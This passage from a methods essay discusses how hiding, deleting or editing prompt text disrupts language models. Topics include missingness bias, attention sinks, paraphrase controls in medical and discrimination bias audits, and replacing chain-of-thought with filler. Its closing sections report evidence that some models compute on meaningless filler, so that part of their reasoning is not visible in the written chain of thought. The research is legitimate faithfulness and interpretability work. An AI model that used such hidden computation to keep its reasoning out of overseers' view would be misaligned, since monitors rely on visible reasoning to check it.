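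They also tried artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed the uninformative features first. Without retraining, a linear model lost accuracy quickly, while retrained models lost none until all 12 uninformative features were gone. All the features shared a common source of noise, so the original model was probably using the uninformative ones to cancel noise in the others. A language model could likewise use a passage that has no bearing on the question.

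In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50's predictions soon changed, even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant patches first. The new predictions drifted towards classes such as crossword puzzle, maze and carton, as if the model were classifying the black squares. The researchers call this systematic drift missingness bias.

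The bias was strong enough to hide any effect of which patches were removed. Removing the patches that LIME, a popular attribution method, had ranked highest for ResNet-50 flipped predictions about as often as removing random ones. A vision transformer processes an image as a set of tokens, so a patch's tokens can be dropped without painting anything over the patch. When patches were removed this way, the model mostly kept its original predictions, and removing the patches that LIME ranked highest did more damage than removing random ones. A method of hiding that is too disruptive can therefore mask a real difference between relevant and irrelevant material.

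The damage also depends on how the hidden parts are arranged. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that removing randomly scattered pixels can disrupt a model more than removing pixels in an orderly way, because the scattered pattern itself adds information. This is another reason to compare hiding a passage with hiding another whole passage, rather than with hiding the same number of scattered tokens.

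### Random words removed from text classifiers

Hase and colleagues ran a similar test on text in 2021. They trained ten copies each of the language models BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks. In SNLI, the model judges how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. In SST-2, it judges whether a film review is positive. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. An SNLI input averages about 24 tokens, so removing 80% left about five.

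| Method of removal | Accuracy compared with the other methods |
|---|---|
| Attention masking | One of the two best |
| Mask symbol | One of the two best |
| Deletion | Up to 4.72 points below attention masking (RoBERTa on SST-2) |
| Zero vector | Up to 10.45 points below the mask symbol (BERT on SST-2) |
| Averaging over generated replacements | Often more than 10 points below the best method |

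Every method removed the same tokens, so differences in lost information can't easily explain these gaps. In the worst case, the zero vectors lowered BERT's score by at least 10 points through disruption alone, and probably by more, since the mask symbol must have caused some disruption too.

The result for generated replacements is harder to interpret because this method was so slow that Hase and colleagues made only one random removal per input. For the other four methods, they made ten and took the majority prediction. Some of the gap may come from the lack of a majority vote. The mask symbol also had an advantage, because BERT and RoBERTa were originally trained to fill in masked words. Its good result may not carry over to models that were not trained this way.

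Comparing methods also assumes that each one removes the information completely. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) compared deleting a word with masking its position after BERT had processed the sentence. The two methods agreed moderately on sentiment strength and only weakly on class probability. Masking at that stage leaves traces of the word in the neighbouring positions, while deletion shifts those positions.

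Hase and colleagues then trained new copies of BERT on a mixture of intact SNLI inputs and inputs with tokens missing. On inputs with missing tokens, these copies scored up to 22.9 points higher than the ordinary ones, and the differences between methods almost disappeared. The new copies were given no more of each input than the ordinary ones, so much of the earlier damage must have come from the ordinary copies' lack of training on inputs with missing tokens.

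Training models on text with gaps also changed how important some tokens appeared. In a further experiment, a search through many random sets of tokens picked the set whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short documents, confidence fell by 55.8 points on ordinary models but by only 31.6 on models trained with gaps. On SNLI, the falls were 87.4 and 84.6 points. The disruption that any gap causes may therefore account for a large part of the apparent importance on BoolQ and very little on SNLI, although the search could also have picked different tokens on the models trained with gaps.

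### Attention sinks

Removing unimportant text does the most damage when that text is the first few tokens of an input. One way to save memory when a model handles very long texts is to keep only the most recent tokens available for attention. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, running Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. They measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token in nats. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between five equally likely tokens.

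| Tokens the model could attend to | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5158.07 |
| The first 4 and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The third row shows that the content of the book's opening words was not essential for predicting the rest, although the first two rows alone could suggest that it was. Line breaks contain nothing from the book, so if the model had needed that content, replacing the words with line breaks would have done about as much damage as dropping them. Dropping the four tokens raised the log loss by 6.86 nats per token, but replacing them with line breaks raised it by only 0.04. More than 99% of the damage was therefore unrelated to the meaning of those tokens.

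Xiao and colleagues trace the damage to softmax, which forces a head's attention weights to add up to one even when no earlier token is relevant. Models learn to put the spare attention on the first tokens, which nearly all later tokens can attend to. If these tokens, called attention sinks, receive 90% of a head's attention, removing them multiplies every other weight by ten, and the later layers receive a mix of information unlike anything in training.

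The damage varied greatly between models. Xiao and colleagues repeated the comparison on 400,000 tokens from a collection of books, and the last column shows the damage calculated from their perplexities.

| Model | First tokens dropped | First four kept | Damage (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 12.09 | 0.58 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 3.42 |
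| Llama-2-7B | 3359.95 | 9.59 | 5.86 |

Training affects how much a model depends on its sinks. Xiao and colleagues trained two small models that differed only in whether every training text began with a special token intended as a sink. When neither model had access to any early tokens, perplexity was 27.87 for the ordinary model and 1,235 for the model trained with the special token. With access to that token, the second model had a perplexity of 18.01, about the same as the ordinary model's with four early tokens.

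Most passages don't contain the first tokens, so these figures don't measure the damage from hiding a typical passage. If a passage does contain them, deleting it is safer than masking it. When Xiao and colleagues discarded the older text and recomputed everything from the recent tokens, the model performed well, presumably because the first remaining token became the new sink.

The problem may also be smaller in newer models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a design in which a gate lets an attention head output nothing, which removes the reason for a sink. It also reports that some researchers regard sinks as a place for unneeded attention, while others think models store information there for later use. If the second view is right, masking the first tokens could remove stored information as well as disrupt the attention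 weights.

### Missing information and misleading replacements

The replacement for a hidden passage can also do damage. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes deletion, which removes information the model needed, from spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Spoofing can make the model treat an input as if it were a different one, or put the model in a state that never occurred in training.

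They measured the difference by disabling components inside GPT-2-small, an early language model, rather than hiding parts of its input. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". They replaced a component's output with zero, its average, or its output on another randomly chosen prompt. They then searched for the constant value that did the least damage.

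None of these four replacements contains information about the current prompt, so they all delete the same information. Any damage beyond what the best constant causes must come from spoofing. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the average and 17.7% as much as the output from another prompt. Spoofing therefore typically caused between two thirds and nine tenths of the damage from the usual methods.

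A researcher who replaces passages with neutral text could likewise try several kinds of filler and use the damage from the least harmful one as the closest estimate of the damage from losing the information. She should choose that filler on prompts separate from those used for the estimate, because the best of several noisy results will look better than it is. The filler must also be the same for every prompt, or at least chosen without regard to the answers, so that it can't reveal them.

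Inserting a token can lower a model's accuracy even when none of the input is hidden. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tested 16 current models on three sets of factual questions and forced each answer to begin with a random token. Accuracy fell for every model on every set, by 22.7 points on average. Gemma-3 12B lost 38.7 points. The smallest drop, 7.3 points, was for Gemma-3 270M, which could answer few of the questions even without the forced token. When the forced token was the correct first token of the answer, accuracy rose by about 18 points. A stray token in a long prompt would probably do less harm than one at the start of the answer, so these figures should be treated as an upper range for the harm from a single token.

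Unfamiliar input can cause damage even when the text stays the same. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) split the text into tokens at random instead of in the usual way, so that "bridge" might become "br" and "idge". The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on four of its tests.

| Test | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | −3.7 | −11.6 | −16.3 |
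| ARC-Challenge (school science) | −1.8 | −14.1 | −37.4 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | −5.0 | −19.2 | −4.0 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | −0.8 | −0.6 | −5.6 |

Of the three models, OLMo had by far the largest drop on ARC-Challenge but the smallest on BoolQ. No single correction for disruption would work even for these models of similar size, so each experiment needs a filler condition run on the task it uses.

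### Deleting text from current models

Deleting information needed to solve a problem formally can do little damage. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on 9,866 yes/no questions about cause and effect, generated by a program called CLADDER. Each question begins by describing the background conditions and which variables influence which others, and a formal solution requires both descriptions. Deleting either description, or both, lowered the models' accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

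The paper concludes that the models probably rely on patterns in the wording rather than causal reasoning. For example, many of the questions about average treatment effects state two probabilities, and comparing them is enough to get the answer. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, scored 87% when trained on superficial features of the questions.

The total drop includes any generic disruption caused by deleting whole descriptions, so that disruption probably lowered these models' scores on this task by no more than about four points. The disruption could have been larger only if removing the text also helped the models, for example by taking away a distraction. This limit is useful because most of the older figures come from much weaker models and more awkward methods, such as zero vectors and blacked-out squares.

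Hiding text that does not matter can have a small effect on average but large effects on individual prompts. Clarke and colleagues found that leaving out a seemingly incidental token could dramatically change the models' answers to particular questions. A striking result on one prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model uses the removed text.

Random removal also gives a baseline for text the model wrote itself. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) scored stretches of reasoning by Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, then deleted the same number of tokens from high-scoring, low-scoring or random stretches. Deleting high-scoring stretches did 1.5% more damage than deleting random ones on one set of problems and 1.1% more on another. Masking attention to the stretches gave the same order, with the most damage from masking high-scoring stretches and the least from masking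 low-scoring ones. The difference in damage between high-scoring and random stretches is small, but the random stretches probably included useful reasoning too.

### Training models to tolerate missing text

Another solution is to train a model on inputs with gaps, so that hiding text disrupts it less. ROAR does this by training a new model for every importance score and every amount of removal. This takes a lot of compute, and the new model may have learned to use different features from the original. For example, if the same information appears in two places and one is removed, the new model can learn to use the other. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that ROAR's benchmark scores have a persistent "blurriness bias".

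Madsen and colleagues trained each model only once. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets. In each training batch, they left half of the examples intact and masked a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in the other half. This did not lower performance on intact inputs. They also tested the models on inputs in which every token was masked, leaving only the length as a clue. On these inputs, a model should do at least as well as it would by always giving the most common answer. RoBERTa fell below this baseline after ordinary fine-tuning but reached it after training with masks.

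A further check compared the model's internal states on masked inputs with those on a validation set. Masked inputs often looked out-of-distribution after ordinary fine-tuning, but almost always passed the test after masked fine-tuning. Passing the test can't prove, however, that an input is familiar in every respect.

The comparison with random masking is more informative once the disruption is reduced. On film reviews, Madsen and colleagues ranked tokens by how much masking each one lowered the model's support for its answer. Masking tokens in that order reduced performance by about 52 points more than random masking did, averaged over all amounts of masking. The difference was about 17 points when they ranked tokens by the size of the effect in either direction. The first ranking removes the words that support the right answer and leaves the words against it, so it can push the model towards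 the opposite answer. Part of the larger drop therefore comes from the words left in the review.

Masked fine-tuning solves the problem of unfamiliar mask symbols, but it changes the model. A model fine-tuned on thousands of prompts with missing passages may learn to rely more on memory, or to look for the missing fact elsewhere in the prompt. Hiding the bridge passage would then do less damage, and the researcher couldn't tell whether fine-tuning had removed an artefact or taught the model a new strategy. This matters a great deal if she wants to know how the original model works, but not if she plans to use the fine-tuned model, as Madsen and colleagues recommend.

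Their method also depends on models trained to fill in masked words. Most chatbots are instead trained to predict the next token, and Madsen and colleagues say the method does not immediately extend to such models. They suggest adding mask tokens during training, or telling the model in the prompt that some of the text is redacted, but leave both to later work.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the model's outputs without changing the model. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions, replacing random words with the string "UNKWORDS". They measured the bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often the model gave each answer before and after the replacement. If the model chose each of four options equally often before, and afterwards chose one 55% of the time and the others 15% each, the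 bias would be 0.20 nats. The bias depended strongly on the share of the input that was missing, so they fitted a separate correction for each share.

The correction applies a linear formula to the model's scores for the possible answers, and it reduced the bias on text, images and tables. However, Sridhar and colleagues fit the formula by making predictions on damaged inputs match those on intact ones, even when the missing words contained the evidence, so it could hide some of the real effect of losing information. It also requires the score for each answer, which some commercial services don't provide. A matched filler control that works by deletion requires only a second altered prompt and the model's ordinary reply.

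## When edits to a prompt are compared with paraphrases of the same size

Researchers often change a detail in a prompt instead of hiding text. Here too, the model may change its answer simply because the prompt is different. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice medical dataset, after removing questions in which gender was clinically relevant. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer on 14.9% of the 919 questions. When the researchers instead paraphrased one sentence of each question without changing the gender, the model changed its answer on 14.1%.

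Like the sheep passage in the Forth Bridge example, the paraphrase estimates how often any edit of that size changes the answer. The effect specific to gender is therefore only 0.8 points on this model, which is not significant (p = 0.27). A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model changed fewer of its answers, 7.4% after gender swaps and 6.0% after paraphrases. The 1.4-point difference was significant (p = 0.04), so gender probably had a small effect of its own on the larger model, although paraphrases changed about four fifths as many answers as gender swaps did.

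### Matching the size of the edit

Swapping a patient's gender may change one word, while making the patient sound more emotional can mean rewriting the whole message. To test whether the size of an edit matters, Yang and colleagues paraphrased 100 patient descriptions, changing 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% or 60% of the tokens, and asked Llama-3.1-8B three yes/no questions about each patient. As the share of changed tokens grew from 5% to 60%, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether the patient should see a clinician. It stayed flat on whether the patient needed a test or referral, because the model almost always answered yes.

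The paraphrase therefore has to change as much text as the edit does, since a larger change would hide a real effect and a smaller one would create a false one. The researchers count the fewest token insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the original prompt into the edited one, and divide by the length of the original. They ask GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changes the same share, measure the result, and send it back for up to 50 attempts until it is within half a percentage point of the target. If no attempt gets that close, they keep the nearest one that doesn't exceed the target.

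In one 58-token message about arm pain after sneezing, the gender swap changed one token. The matching paraphrase also changed one token, turning a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache". Larger edits were much harder to match:

| Share of tokens changed by the edit | Number of paraphrases | Within half a point of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 157 | 153 |
| 5% to 20% | 47 | 47 |
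| More than 20% | 196 | 43 |

Nearly all the edits in the last row changed the patient's style of writing. Some added so much text that the share exceeded 100%. An expressive rewrite of the sneezing message changed 222 tokens, while the closest paraphrase changed 142. Every paraphrase outside the tolerance changed too little text, which makes a finding of no difference for style edits more convincing and a significant effect less so. For gender edits, 196 of the 200 paraphrases were within the tolerance.

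### The reanalysis of MedPerturb

The 100 patient descriptions come from MedPerturb, a dataset for testing whether irrelevant changes to a medical case alter treatment recommendations. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared four language models with medical students on the same three questions. They measured mutual information, which is how much knowing the answer to the original case helps predict the answer to the edited one. It was significantly higher for the students on nearly every comparison, and they concluded that gender and style influence the models more than they influence people.

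Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama models and added the paraphrases. The edits swapped the patient's gender, removed all signs of gender, added uncertain phrases such as "I think", or added expressive language such as exclamations. They ran 120 tests (four edits, three questions, two models and five measures of change). To allow for the number of tests, they counted a result as significant only if p was below about 0.004.

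Only five tests passed, all for expressive language on the 8B model. Expressive language changed the answer about managing at home 17 points more often than the matched paraphrases did. No gender edit had a significant effect on either model.

Reporting that 5 of 120 tests were significant makes the evidence against an effect look stronger than it is. The five measures describe the same model's responses to the same prompts, so the 120 tests amount to 24 comparisons, two of which had a significant result. Of the 120 tests, 72 used the less sensitive measures based on final answers. Four of the other 48, which used divergences between the models' probabilities, were significant.

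The choice of control affected the results for style but not for gender. Yang and colleagues also used a simpler control, which put the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" in front of each case. Compared with this control, expressive language changed the answer about managing at home 26 points more often on the 8B model and 10 points more often on the 70B model, both significant differences. The gender edits still had no significant effect. The extra significant results for style probably arose because the style edits changed much more text.

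The reanalysis weakens the idea that these models respond to gender in particular, but it doesn't test the original comparison with people. The original finding could still be correct, because a model that reacts more than medical students do to any rewording will also react more to a change of gender. To learn whether the gap between models and people is specific to gender, researchers would have to show people the paraphrases too. The reanalysis also did not cover GPT-4 or the specialised medical model, both of which were in the original study.

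### Why rerunning the same prompt is a weaker control

A model that samples its answers can give different answers to the same prompt. So Yang and colleagues drew ten answers to each version of each case and checked whether the answers to the original and edited versions differed more than random sampling would explain.

On this test, 14 of the 24 comparisons were significant. These were all 12 comparisons for style edits and two for gender swaps on the 70B model. When the edits were compared with matched paraphrases, 12 of those 14 were not significant on any measure. A researcher who had controlled only for sampling noise could have concluded that the 70B model responds to gender itself.

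But the two tests differ in more than the control. The sampling test used ten written answers per prompt, while the paraphrase test used probabilities or majority votes. The paraphrase test is also more demanding, because the edit must cause more change than another edit does. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much these differences contributed to the drop from 14 to two.

In *EQUITRIAGE*, a study of how five models rate the urgency of emergency patients, Young and Matthews (2026) compared the effect of their edits with sampling noise. They swapped the gender and first name in 9,346 cases, and the models changed their ratings in between 9.9% and 43.8% of them. Rerunning the same prompt changed the rating in about 0.4% of cases. The swaps clearly had a larger effect than rerunning, but a paraphrase might also have caused many of the changes.

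Ordinary rewording is a weaker explanation for Young and Matthews's evidence about direction, because there is no obvious reason why it would favour men. When DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the two versions differently, it gave the woman the lower urgency 2.15 times as often as it gave it to the man. The ratio was 1.34 for Gemini-3-Flash. When Young and Matthews changed only the gender and kept the name, the ratio fell to 1.57 for DeepSeek and 1.00 for Gemini. The name therefore affected the result on both models, which changing the name and gender together would not have shown.

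### Can the method find real effects?

To check that comparing edits with paraphrases doesn't hide real effects, Yang and colleagues tested an edit that should change the model's answer. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The swap changed the 8B Llama model's answer in 87% of cases and the 70B model's in 96%. Matched paraphrases changed the 8B model's answer in about 3% of cases and never changed the 70B model's.

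They also tried an edit that should not matter, raising the patient's age by one year and asking the same question. On the 8B model, one of the five measures barely reached significance (p = 0.046) and the other four did not, which is not surprising with five tests.

These checks show that the method can detect an enormous effect and rarely reports one where none should exist. They provide little evidence about small effects, which most studies of bias look for. In simulations, the divergence measures detected moderate effects well, and the false positive rate averaged 4.3%, close to the intended 5%. But the simulations assume that the effect of the edit and general noise add in log-odds.

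The best evidence that the method can find a small effect comes from Bias-in-Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. Yang and colleagues took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, and asked two Qwen models which profession each person had. They measured the log-odds of "professor" after swapping the gender and after a matched paraphrase, and fitted

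$$\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the log-odds after the gender swap minus the log-odds after the paraphrase, $d_i$ is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining variation. A negative $\beta$ means that making the person female moves the model away from "professor".

The estimate was −0.52 for the 8B model and −0.49 for the 32B model, both far larger than chance would explain. A shift of −0.5 in the log-odds cuts the odds of "professor" by about 40%. But the models were usually so confident that the shift rarely changed their answer. Gender swaps flipped only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrases did. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the effect on the log-odds was still clear, but the difference in flip rates on the 8B model was no longer significant.

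Swapping gender in both directions also removes some of the general effect of editing, without any paraphrase. Suppose that any edit raises the log-odds of "professor" by 0.3, and that changing the gender lowers them by a further 0.5 for a swap to female and raises them by 0.5 for a swap to male. A swap to female then changes the log-odds by −0.2, and a swap to male changes them by +0.8. Subtracting the second change from the first and halving the result gives −0.5, the effect of changing the gender to female alone. The general effect of editing cancels completely only if it is the same for men's and women's biographies.

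### Two audits of discrimination

Yang and colleagues' reanalysis of DiscrimEval leaves out the direction of effects. DiscrimEval is a set of decisions about people that *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) used to test Claude 2.0. Yang and colleagues ran 70 of its scenarios on the same two Llama models. Their reference was a white 60-year-old man, and they made 14 alternative versions by changing his race, gender or age. On the 70B model, changing his race to Black raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 1.00 on average, which would move a 50% chance to 73%.

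None of the 14 changes had a significantly larger effect than matched paraphrases on either model. Yang and colleagues say their result does not contradict the original finding on Claude, because they tested different models.

The tests compare how far the answers moved but ignore the direction. Suppose a change of race raises the log-odds by 1 in every scenario, while paraphrases raise them by 1 in half the scenarios and lower them by 1 in the other half. If every scenario starts at even odds, both edits cause the same amount of divergence. The test then finds no difference, even though only the change of race consistently favours one group.

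The results leave this possibility open. All four changes of race raised the average log-odds of a "yes" on both models, as did both changes of gender. Yang and colleagues argue that their regression is less suited to comparing several groups with one reference person, but they had the log-odds for every version and could have tested whether a change of race shifted the log-odds further in one direction than a paraphrase did. Until someone runs that test, "0 of 14" is weak evidence that these models treat the groups alike.

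They ran a directional test on Q-Pain, a set of 50 cases about whether to prescribe pain medication. They first repeated the dataset's original experiment on GPT-2 Large, an early language model, and found significant differences in 5 of 28 comparisons between groups defined by race and gender. In four of the five, a paraphrase also had a significant effect. They suggest that the apparent racial bias may largely reflect the model's sensitivity to wording.

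That inference doesn't test the difference between the two effects, a weakness that Nieuwenhuis and colleagues also found in neuroscience papers. The regression tests that difference for Black or Asian men compared with white men on GPT-2 and two Qwen models. None of the six comparisons with paraphrases showed significantly worse treatment of Black or Asian men. For Asian men on GPT-2, the estimated effect was close to zero (−0.004 in log-odds). But none of the six comparisons involved any of the five pairs of groups that had differed significantly in the first experiment.

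### Whether paraphrases make the test too strict

A paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning of a medical case. Yang and colleagues point out that the paraphrases would then cause more change than rewording alone, making a real effect of gender harder to detect. Their own examples show how easily this happens. "Fairly intense" may sound worse than "somewhat intense". The experiment is about whether patients need care, and the long paraphrase of the sneezing message ends by asking whether to "consider this urgent", which the original did not ask.

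Changes to the same number of tokens can also differ in importance. Replacing an adverb and replacing a symptom, for example, can each change one token. Yang and colleagues used only one paraphrase for each edit of each case, so a poor paraphrase could distort the comparison. Several paraphrases per case would show how much the result depends on the text chosen, just as several filler passages would in the Forth Bridge experiment.

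The medical samples are also small. Suppose that gender edits and paraphrases each change about 10% of 100 answers, independently. The difference between the two rates then has a standard error of about 4 points, so the rate for gender edits would have to be about 11 points higher than the rate for paraphrases to pass the corrected threshold. The divergence measures can detect smaller effects, but the flip rates can't rule out a bias that would matter in a hospital.

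The larger MedQA sample narrows the range of possible effects. The p-value of 0.27 for the difference of 0.8 points corresponds to a standard error of about 1.3 points and a 95% interval of roughly −2 to +3 points. Gender could therefore account for anywhere from none to about a fifth of the 8B model's flips.

### A later study by the MedPerturb team

None of the teams whose work Yang and colleagues reanalysed appears to have published a direct reply. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) comes closest, but does not cite the reanalysis. It repeats the claim that models are more sensitive than physicians to gender and tone, using five models, 6,232 versions of medical cases and qualified doctors instead of students.

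As a different control, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated their analysis on cases where the majority of physicians gave the same recommendation before and after the edit, since an edit might change what a case means medically. They scored both physicians and models against the physicians' majority answer to the original version. The physicians' average accuracy rose by 0.8 points after the edits, while the models' fell by between 1.3 points (MedGemma-27B) and 14.2 points (DeepSeek-R1-32B).

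This makes it less likely that changes in medical meaning caused the drop, but paraphrases might have caused a similar one. In the full set of cases, DeepSeek's accuracy on whether a patient needed a visit fell from 82.8% to 59.6% when the gender was swapped and to 59.5% when it was removed. We would expect such similar drops from two different edits if the model reacts badly to edits in general. Gourabathina and colleagues also compared accuracy for patients who were originally female and originally male, and most of the gaps were not significant. The exception was MedGemma, which was less accurate for female patients on whether they needed a visit, both before and after the swap.

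Researchers could combine the two controls by having physicians read the paraphrases as well as the gender edits, and keeping only the cases where neither changed the physicians' recommendation. The paraphrases would then be less likely to make the test too strict, and any extra change in the model's output after a gender edit would be better evidence that the model was responding to gender.

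## Replacing a model's written reasoning with filler

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Deleting this text removes both its content and some of the computation the model does before answering. The model can use what it computes at earlier tokens when it processes later ones, so a hundred tokens between the question and the answer give it a hundred extra positions for working on the problem, regardless of their content.

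To separate the two losses, researchers can put meaningless tokens where the reasoning stood. Let $S_0$ and $S_P$ again be the scores with the text intact and with filler of the same length in its place, and let $S_D$ be the score with nothing in its place. Then

$$S_0 - S_D = (S_0 - S_P) + (S_P - S_D).$$

The first difference measures what the words contribute, and the second what the extra tokens contribute. This reading assumes that filler's only effect is to give the model room to compute.

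### The test with dots

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each. They then replaced the reasoning with strings of dots, starting with no dots and adding five tokens at a time up to the length of the longest chain.

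Reasoning helped most on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, raising accuracy from 28% to 43%. Filler dots did not raise accuracy on any of the eight sets, so extra tokens alone don't explain this model's 15-point gain on AQuA.

The dots could still have given the model a small benefit from extra computation while also disrupting it enough to cancel that benefit, so the test would show no gain. Accuracy fell slightly on two of the sets as the strings grew longer, and Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model had rarely seen such text in training. The model might also compute more on its own words than on dots. On the other seven sets, reasoning itself added less than five points, so there was little gain for extra computation to explain.

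In another test, they cut the reasoning short, and the final answer changed more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Cutting the reasoning removes tokens as well as words, but the test with dots showed that extra tokens did not help this model, so the changes on AQuA probably came from the missing words.

In a third test, Lanham and colleagues had a language model write a mistaken version of one sentence of the reasoning, and the original model then rewrote everything after it. This avoids ending the reasoning abruptly. However, rewriting can change the answer even without a mistake, because the model samples its words at random. A matched control would keep the original sentence and have the original model rewrite everything after it.

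Later researchers have weakened the filler test. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole chain with a single ellipsis, citing evidence that filler without repetition gives more reliable measurements. If the answer changes, the paper counts the reasoning as faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. A single ellipsis avoids the long, strange string of dots but no longer matches the length of the reasoning, so the answer could change because the model has lost room to compute. The 2023 test was designed to exclude that explanation.

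### When filler improves the answer

Some newer models do better with filler than with nothing. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on multiplying four-digit numbers and on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations. They gave the models ten worked examples and told them to answer immediately. In the filler condition, they put the numbers from 1 to 100, about 200 tokens, between each question and its answer. The filler was the same for every question, so it gave no information about any particular answer.

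The table shows accuracy (%) for seven of the models.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
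| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

The paper describes its error margins as 95% intervals, but most of them match a single standard error for 1,000 problems. The gains of about 10 points are clear even with intervals twice as wide. Sonnet's 4.8-point gain on multiplication is less certain.

The largest gain in the study, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is also the least reliable. When asked to write out the counting numbers before answering, the model wrote explicit reasoning in about 90% of its answers. The researchers discarded those answers, and the remaining problems were probably easier. Opus 4.5's scores show how large this bias can be. It scored 67.4% on arithmetic after the same kind of selection, but 57.0% when the researchers inserted the filler themselves and made it answer directly. They couldn't do this for Opus 4.6,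 GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5, so the table omits those models.

These results don't contradict the 2023 experiment, which tested one much older model on different tasks with a different filler. Baherwani and colleagues cite 2024 work in which filler helped only models trained to use it, and a 2025 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt in which recent models benefited without such training. GLM-5, one of the newer models, did not improve significantly on either task, however.

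### Whether the model computes on the filler

A test of filler position supports the idea that Opus 4.5 uses the filler to compute. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised its accuracy by 8.9 points on multiplication and 6.7 on arithmetic, while repeating it before the question changed accuracy by only +1.6 and −1.6 points. The gain therefore doesn't come simply from a longer prompt or from the word "pause". When the filler comes first, the model processes it without access to the question, so it can't use it to work on the answer. Removing a hint about the filler from the instructions made almost no difference, so the model wasn't just following an instruction to use it.

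Filler after the question also moves the answer further from the question and changes how the model distributes attention, and either could affect the score. To test for such effects, Baherwani and colleagues masked attention inside Qwen3-235B, whose internals researchers can access. On multiplication without worked examples, adding counting numbers as filler raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Accuracy was still 60.7% when the researchers blocked attention from the filler to everything before it, including the question. The model can't have used the filler tokens to work on the question when they had no access to it, so nearly all of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps the change in positions or attention.

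Blocking the filler from attending to one part of the prompt at a time gave results too noisy to identify a source. With counting numbers as filler and no worked examples, blocking the filler from attending to itself lowered accuracy from 50.8% to 48.1%. But three other runs of the same setup without blocking scored from 47.2% to 50.4%, so the 2.7-point drop could easily be chance.

Another experiment found information about the answer in the model's internal state across the filler. Qwen3-235B had to count the variables in a piece of code, and the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the right answer from that state. At one layer, the classifier was right 70.0% of the time when the filler was a list of animals and 54.7% when it was the Fibonacci sequence, against 20% by chance. The list of animals also helped the model more than the Fibonacci sequence did. These results fit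 the idea that the model computes on the filler, but Baherwani and colleagues warn that the model may not use information that a classifier can find.

The masking result applies to a gain of about three points on Qwen, and it doesn't show that the larger gains on Claude have the same cause. Outsiders can't mask attention inside Claude, so the position test is the best evidence about that model. The test makes it likely that Claude is computing on the question, but doesn't prove it.

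### Choosing filler for a baseline

If filler helps a model, replacing its reasoning with filler understates how much the model loses without the reasoning. Suppose Opus 4.5 scored 95% on the arithmetic problems with written reasoning. Deleting the reasoning would then lower its score by 49.2 points, and replacing it with counting numbers would lower it by 38.0. A researcher could attribute 38.0 points to the content of the reasoning and 11.2 to the extra tokens, but only if 200 tokens of reasoning, apart from their content, help the model as much as 200 tokens of counting.

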